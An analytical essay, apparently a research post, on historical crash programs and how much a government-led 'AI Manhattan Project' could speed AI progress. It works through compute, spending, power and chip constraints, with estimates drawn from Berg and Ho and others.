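Grace found that sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincided with jumps, which might suggest that a crash program's jump will lead to more fast progress. About 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of any kind, and in 14 of those, or about 70 percent, a jump coincided with a sharp change of rate.

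The crash programs did worse at speeding up later progress. Leaving out radar, whose jump depends on the choice of tubes, six programs in the table produced a jump of at least ten years on their chosen measure, but only the bomb and the V-2 were followed by clearly faster progress. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausibly because a program with one goal often ends when it reaches that goal, whereas a company that finds a better method usually wants to keep selling the results.

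Lasting progress needed a customer who kept buying, whether public or private, and room for improvement. Pharmacies replaced the Army as buyers of penicillin, but Apollo had no second customer, and airlines did not want more Concordes. Governments were almost the only buyers of nuclear weapons and large rockets, yet progress in both continued because rival governments kept paying. Intercontinental missiles had equally committed buyers, but their speed was already near its limit.

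Progress can also continue through a new field. During the Manhattan Project, scientists used explosives to produce flashes in argon gas that were brighter than any earlier artificial light. The maximum intensity of artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year, and over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90 percent a year. Lasers, a separate invention, accounted for most of that growth. They had customers almost at once, and surgeons performed the first successful laser eye operation within 18 months.

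None of the nine programs is a clear case of a level shift. The formula for research effort predicts one whenever a program ends and effort returns to its old level, but this rarely happened. Effort collapsed after Apollo, while the Cold War kept it far above its prewar level in radar and rocketry.

### Neglected fields

A fixed sum of money increases total effort by a larger factor in a field where few people are working, so by the formula a program in such a field should gain more years of progress. The V-2 and Strategic Computing are the extremes. The German army had almost no competition in rocketry, whereas DARPA's whole program was small compared with the chip industry.

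The greater number of jumps in product features indirectly supports this, but Grace's list of things still to investigate includes the direct question of whether trends jump less when more effort goes into improving them.

Neglect is also mixed with other causes in these cases. Nuclear explosives and travel beyond Earth orbit were among the fields with little earlier investment, but the minimum physical requirements for success were enough to guarantee a large jump in both. Penicillin was neglected too, but its jump was only about four years, and Britain was close behind.

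People often neglect a field because nobody will pay for the results. A program can easily set a record in such a field, but the work is hard to continue afterwards, as it was after Apollo. German rocketry might also have stopped in 1945 if two victorious governments had not wanted missiles.

### What haste costs

The formula for research effort implies a price for speed. If a job needs a fixed amount of work, T × m^λ, a shorter time T requires a larger multiple of normal effort m. The total cost is m × T, which is proportional to

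(1/T)^((1−λ)/λ)

Halving the time doubles the cost if λ is 0.5, multiplies it by 16 if λ is 0.2, and multiplies it by about 1.26 if λ is 0.75. Economists call the exponent in this expression the elasticity of cost with respect to time. It is roughly the percentage by which the cost rises when a project takes 1 percent less time.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied this trade-off between time and cost in twenty-nine product innovations, and what makes its elasticity higher or lower. Teece (2008) did the same for twenty projects that set up factories abroad using American technology. Finishing faster cost more in all of Teece's estimated trade-offs. Speeding up a project raised its cost more when the technology had not been used commercially before and when the project was large. Most crash programs meet both conditions, although building a factory from a company's existing know-how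 is much easier than building a Moon rocket.

Peck and Scherer's *The weapons acquisition process* (1962) studied twelve weapons programs and seven commercial developments. According to Williamson's *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes* (2014), the 1962 study found a correlation of 0.57 between how late a program was and how far it went over budget, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. People often misread data like this. It shows that programs in trouble tend to run late and overspend together, but not what a government would pay to finish early.

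Later studies of troubled programs also disagree about whether delays go with cost overruns. Williamson quotes a 1990 study by Drezner and Smith that found no relationship between the two. An earlier study found that doubling the time spent producing the same number of weapons added 7 to 10 percentage points to cost growth, so slow production can be expensive too. Among the American weapons programs in Williamson's own data, 60 percent finished late and 8 percent finished early.

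Scherer's model isolates one cost of haste, the money spent on approaches that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and each takes a year and costs one unit. Trying them all at once costs ten units and takes one year. Trying one a year and stopping at the first success costs about 4.5 units and takes about 4.5 years on average. The hurried program costs a little over twice as much and finishes more than three years sooner.

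The extra cost of speed rises with the certainty a government wants. Scherer found that making every attempt at once costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the attempts over 25 periods for a 99 percent chance of success, but only 1.4 times as much for a 50 percent chance. The more valuable an early result is, the more this extra cost is worth paying. The Manhattan Project's duplicate methods of enriching uranium were reasonable given what its leaders thought a German bomb would mean.

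Another way to save time is to start production before development is complete. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, says that overlapping the two can get a weapon into service sooner and may also reduce overhead. Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971), in *System Acquisition Strategies*, thought it better to finish development first, which they expected to avoid expensive changes on the production line without delaying the first usable weapon much. They found that typical American weapons programs of the 1960s cost about 40 percent more than planned and ran about 15 percent late, and that the overruns were strongly correlated with the size of the technical advance.

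Foote's history has examples for and against overlapping the stages of a program. The P-47 fighter first flew ten months after its designers started, and it was in combat over Europe less than three years after the work began. But testing forced so many changes that the first several hundred aircraft were not fit for combat. The Atlas missile, which the Air Force planned from the start with overlapping stages, was operational in five years and more accurate than its planners asked for. The Snark cruise missile, developed in the same period under ordinary rules, finished six years behind schedule. Its managers tried to overlap stages only after the program was in trouble. Atlas also had the highest national priority, so the comparison cannot show how much its methods contributed.

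Haste harms staff in ways that budgets don't show. Foote cites a wartime study of aircraft makers in which every company visited had lost key people, at least temporarily, to nervous breakdowns and other illnesses caused by overwork. When Lockheed's engineers finished designing the P-80 jet in record time, 30 percent of them were sick.

### The programs that people forget

Most of these programs are well known because they produced something impressive, and that biases any lesson drawn from them. The United States spent about fifteen years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy canceled the project in 1961. No reactor ever powered an aircraft in flight. The project cost nearly half as much as the Manhattan Project, but people rarely mention it when they argue for a new crash program.

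Seven of the eight programs built roughly what they set out to build, though the results were not always useful. Adding the nuclear aircraft, the Soviet N1 Moon rocket and Boeing's supersonic airliner would lower that to seven of eleven. Also adding the Snark and Navaho cruise missiles would lower it to seven of thirteen, although Foote treats those two as normally managed projects rather than crash programs. The true success rate depends on how many other failures belong on the list, and nobody seems to have counted them.

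Even a fair sample of eight programs would be too small to estimate the success rate precisely. With seven successes out of eight, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 47 percent to more than 99 percent. The programs were also not independent, since the V-2 led to the R-7 and the Saturn V, Lockheed's team built both spy planes, and the hydrogen bomb made the American missile practical.

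It is just as hard to say how often crash programs cause large jumps. In AI Impacts' data, the average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once every thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have a 1 percent chance of one in any ten-year period, yet two of the nine programs, the bomb and the intercontinental missile, produced one. However, many of the trends include centuries of slow progress before 1800, and most jumps came later. Researchers also tend to choose how to measure a program after seeing what it achieved.

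With five explanations and nine programs, some explanations will seem to fit by luck. The claim that thresholds make jumps larger is the safest, because comparing two measures of the same rocket does not depend on which programs people remember. The claim that neglected fields offer the largest jumps is the most doubtful, because almost nobody had worked on nuclear-powered aircraft before 1946, and the program to build them produced no jump.

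## What a concentrated AI program could add

In 2024 Americans in and around government began calling for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence. Relative to the size of the economy, private companies now spend several times more on AI than the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. A crash program would therefore have to provide either much more money or something other than money.

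### The proposals and the Genesis Mission

In "The Project", a chapter of his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might keep their legal independence and work as contractors, as Boeing does for the Defense Department. His main reasons were security and control, rather than speed. He thought that private companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing a finished model, and that no chief executive should control something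 with so much military power.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (November 2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI at the top of its recommendations to Congress. The program would include multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others at American suppliers. It did not say how much the program should cost.

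In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. Officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

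In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and that the Genesis Mission had picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The $5 billion covers much more than these projects, which were funded through a $293 million competition, or about $1 million per project (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). In October the Department of Energy added twelve larger awards, worth $159 million in total, for work on fusion reactors, enzymes, geothermal energy and other subjects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

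The Genesis Mission is not a crash program in the sense used here, because it spreads its money over hundreds of teams with different goals. It looks more like a peacetime version of Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it is "limited by funding" and will take a decade. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to their models.

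Some people object to the comparison with the atomic bomb altogether, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that no company was trying to build an atomic bomb to sell in 1942, whereas several of the world's richest companies are already racing to build more powerful AI.

### A training run two years early

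*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what an AI crash program could do. Berg and Ho wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. They looked at the size of the training run, the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). As of July 2025, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 3, had taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

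Berg and Ho supposed that the government pooled the American companies' AI computers in one project and that spending reached Apollo's peak share of GDP. They put this share at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of spending, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at first, and 30 percent more each year. The run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips averaging 40 percent of their top speed. Using less precise numbers would double the speed. That gives

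0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho also estimated the hardware directly from Nvidia's chip sales. They calculated that by the end of 2027 the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the speed and utilization from the first calculation, I get about 1.9 × 10²⁹ for the same chips, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ they settled on.

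That is 500 times the size of Grok 3's run. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 500-fold increase takes

log 500 / log 4 ≈ 4.5 years

so it would have come around the end of 2029. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would be two years early. Berg and Ho also estimated that pooling the computers, without any other help, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. At fourfold growth that is worth 1 to 1.2 years, which matches their figure of about one year.

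Very little of the two-year gain comes from government money. Berg and Ho noted that $244 billion a year was about what they expected American companies to spend on AI hardware anyway. Because the trend is fourfold growth a year, a training run two years early would be 16 times as large as the trend predicts. Pooling the companies' hardware accounts for a factor of four to five. The remaining factor of three or four must come mostly from using nearly all the country's AI computers for a single run lasting 100 days. Companies don't do that because they need the machines to serve customers and run experiments.

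### Private spending has passed Apollo

Private investment has grown sharply since that estimate. West (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that these four companies and Oracle will make more than $800 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Berg and Ho's program would have cost less than a third of that projected total per year. At the projected rate, the five companies would spend as much as the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission in a little over two days.

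| Effort | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, if agencies spent $5 billion in one year | 0.02% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.7–0.8% |
| AI computing, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| AI buildout, projected average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The early 2026 figure comes from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). It is low compared with the companies' budgets because it covers only investment inside the United States, and Epoch AI counts only computer spending above the trend from before the AI boom. The budgets also cover construction abroad and purchases unrelated to AI.

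The 3.6 percent is a projection by Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia. It assumes that builders will complete data centers drawing 183 gigawatts by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Relative to the economy, that would be a bigger investment boom than the canals, the railroads or the interstate highways. The estimate is not very stable, since Columbia Business School reported an earlier version at 2.8 percent, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that demand for AI and access to power are both uncertain. Even half of the projected spending, though, would average more than twice Apollo's peak share for eight years.

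More private spending also means a merged project could do more. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share holds, the country would have about 72 million H100-equivalents. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that is enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times their estimate. Private companies would have paid for nearly all of those chips.

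### What a state could still add

The formula for research effort gives a rough idea of whether adding money or merging projects would matter more. If the government added Apollo's share of GDP, about $250 billion a year, to the $800 billion, effort would rise to 1.3 times its normal level. If it instead merged the competing projects and gave the leading team 4.5 times its present resources, m would be 4.5.

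Normal effort in AI is also growing very fast, which shrinks any lead a concentrated program could gain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows how many months ahead a three-year program would put AI if normal effort grows at that rate.

| λ | 1.3 times the effort (more money) | 4.5 times the effort (merger) |
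|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 19 months |

Extra funding on the scale of Apollo would bring AI progress forward by about three months at best. Merging the companies would bring it forward by roughly a year, similar to Berg and Ho's answer, although this calculation is about overall progress rather than the size of one training run. The merger figures are probably too high, because companies already learn from each other's products, publications and former employees, so a merged team would not have 4.5 times as many useful ideas.

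Pooling computing power also adds less as the industry becomes more concentrated. Dean estimated that the leading company had 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025 and would have 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027. If American machines make up 72 percent of the total, pooling them would multiply the leader's computing power by 7 to 14 at the 2025 shares, but only by about 4 to 5 at the 2027 shares.

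A government could probably help more with electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites has become as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. xAI built its first large data center in just over four months, but Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch estimate that a power plant of more than 3 gigawatts takes about five years to build. Officials could speed up permits. They could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put chosen orders first, to get turbines sooner or take power from existing plants.

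Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and thought a government could obtain it. They pointed to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 and suggested expanding sites in Texas or Pennsylvania, which would take about 2 to 6 percent of the state's generating capacity. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate looks low, because they assumed that a chip working at 40 percent of its top speed uses only 40 percent of its full power. Dean's forecast of 550 watts for each H100-equivalent in 2027 gives 15 gigawatts for the same 27 million chips. That would be much harder to supply, but it is less than a tenth of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects private builders to complete by 2032.

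A priority rating such as DX would do less for an AI program than priority ratings did for penicillin. The penicillin plants were so small that giving them priority for steel affected hardly anyone else. AI companies already buy a large share of the world's most advanced chips and memory, so giving one AI project priority would mostly take chips away from other AI projects, with much the same effect as merging them.

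Of the things a concentrated program could add, Aschenbrenner cared most about secrecy. The government would vet and constantly monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, and guard the data centers. These measures might keep a lead from disappearing overnight, since anyone who steals a model gets the result of the whole training run. But some good researchers would refuse to work under these conditions, and the rest would find it harder to learn from outsiders. A secret AI project could also delay later inventions, as the wartime secrecy orders did, and the delay would be a serious drawback in a field that moves this fast.

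### Two years against the ten-year test

A two-year gain falls far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity, and a ten-year gain would be very hard to achieve in AI training. At fourfold annual growth, ten years of progress is a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. To be ten years ahead of the trend at the end of 2027, a training run would need about 1.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At Berg and Ho's prices, that would cost several hundred times annual world output.

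The result depends on how fast the largest runs are growing, and that growth may have slowed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Grok 3's run. As a reply to the post points out, this does not rule out that Anthropic's most capable models used more, so nobody outside the companies can say what the current record is. The table repeats Berg and Ho's calculation for slower growth.

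| Growth of the largest run | Time for a 500-fold increase | Years early, if done in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 4.5 years | 2.0 |
| 2.5 times a year | 6.8 years | 4.3 |
| 2 times a year | 9.0 years | 6.5 |

Even if the record were only doubling every year, a 500-fold jump would put the program about nine years ahead of the trend, short of the ten-year mark. The jump would count only if growth were below about 86 percent a year.

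The test measures a jump against the field's usual rate of progress, so a large jump in AI can look small. At their old pace, chemical explosives became about 0.3 percent stronger in two years, while the computing used to train AI grows 16-fold in the same time. A lead of a given number of years can therefore be trivial in one technology and decisive in another. The Allies benefited greatly from being two or three years ahead of Germany in radar.

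Computer security gives some idea of what a lead in AI might be worth. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. An intelligence agency that had such a model two years before anyone else could have broken into many computers.

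Some measures of AI might also show a much larger jump than training runs do. A measure that counts AI only once it can do a scientist's entire job would stay at zero through years of improvement and then rise suddenly, as the transatlantic speed record did when aircraft became able to cross the ocean. If a crash program passed that point first, the measure would jump sharply even if rivals were only a year behind.

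### Reasons to expect a larger jump

The small size of Anthropic's training runs may reflect an underused discovery, like those that helped earlier crash programs move fastest. If developers can build excellent models with 10²⁶ FLOP, they must have found much more efficient methods, which a national project could in principle apply with 2,000 times as much computing. If the methods work equally well at that scale, the resulting model might perform far better than expected from the old relationship between computing and performance.

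I doubt this gives a government much of an advantage. The companies already have the methods and could afford much larger runs than 10²⁶ FLOP. Presumably they get more value from using their computers for other things, such as running experiments or serving customers. The magnetron was different because, when the British invented it, hardly anyone had both the money and the motive to build radar around it. An AI discovery could stay unused for long only if it needed more computing than any single company has, and nobody has publicly identified one that does.

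AI that does AI research is a stronger reason to think a concentrated program could break the trend. Dean's forecast supposes that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superhuman AI researcher at 50 times human speed, using only 6 percent of its computers. A merged project would have several times as many copies and, more importantly, several times as many computers for their experiments. Better AI would speed up its research further, so a one-year lead might keep growing instead of fading. That would change the slope of the trend, which few of the historical programs did.

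In the industries that economists have measured, better technology has not sped up discovery enough to sustain such a loop. AI might be an exception because it does the research itself. Dean describes this part of the forecast as far more speculative than the estimates of chip production.

Companies have already started this process without a state program. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, above what the earlier trend for its type of model would have predicted. A faster private trend makes a widening lead more plausible, but it also means that a government starting now would be joining a feedback loop that is already under way, and might slow it down while staff relocated.

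### Reasons to expect a smaller one

Adding computers can't speed up some of the work. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally run a series of smaller tests before a large training run, to find problems that appear only at scale. Going from Grok 3 to a run 500 times as large in fourfold steps takes four or five steps. If each step needs a 100-day run, and the runs happen one after another, they take about 450 days. That is half of the two and a half years that Berg and Ho allowed, not counting time to analyze failures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected, and Berg and Ho think problems of scale may have been part of the reason. The V-2's engineers had the same difficulty with their test launches.

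Chips may be scarcer than the estimate assumes. The estimate also ignores the effect of a huge new buyer on prices, as Berg and Ho acknowledge. Dean expected the supply of AI chips to be limited until 2027 by high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which connects a processor closely to its memory. A Federal Reserve note (July 2026) described high-bandwidth memory as "becoming a binding constraint". Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, along with about 70 percent of the world's ordinary memory chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does most of the packaging. An American priority rating does not bind factories in South Korea or Taiwan, so extra government spending might mainly raise prices for everyone.

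Merging the companies would also end the competition between them. Today several teams with different ideas try to beat each other, and customers quickly find out which ideas work. A single project could commit to one wrong technical plan, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did. Competition may matter less if the most important step is building a bigger computer, but the small size of Anthropic's training runs suggests other steps matter more.

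A merger could even reduce total funding. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the five companies' investment in 2026 will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly rely on loans and outside investors. The lenders expect AI companies to pay rent on the data centers, and those companies expect to pay it from sales. If the government took most of the chips away from customers for a hundred days or longer, much of that income would stop. Replacing half of the five companies' spending would cost about $400 billion a year, which as a share of the economy is more than one and a half times Apollo's peak. The refusal of $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office does not suggest that Congress is ready to spend that much.

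The political conditions that lead to a crash program might also cut off its supplies. Most of the historical programs began because of a war or the fear of one. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could persuade Washington to start a national AI project, but such a war could also stop Nvidia from delivering the chips.
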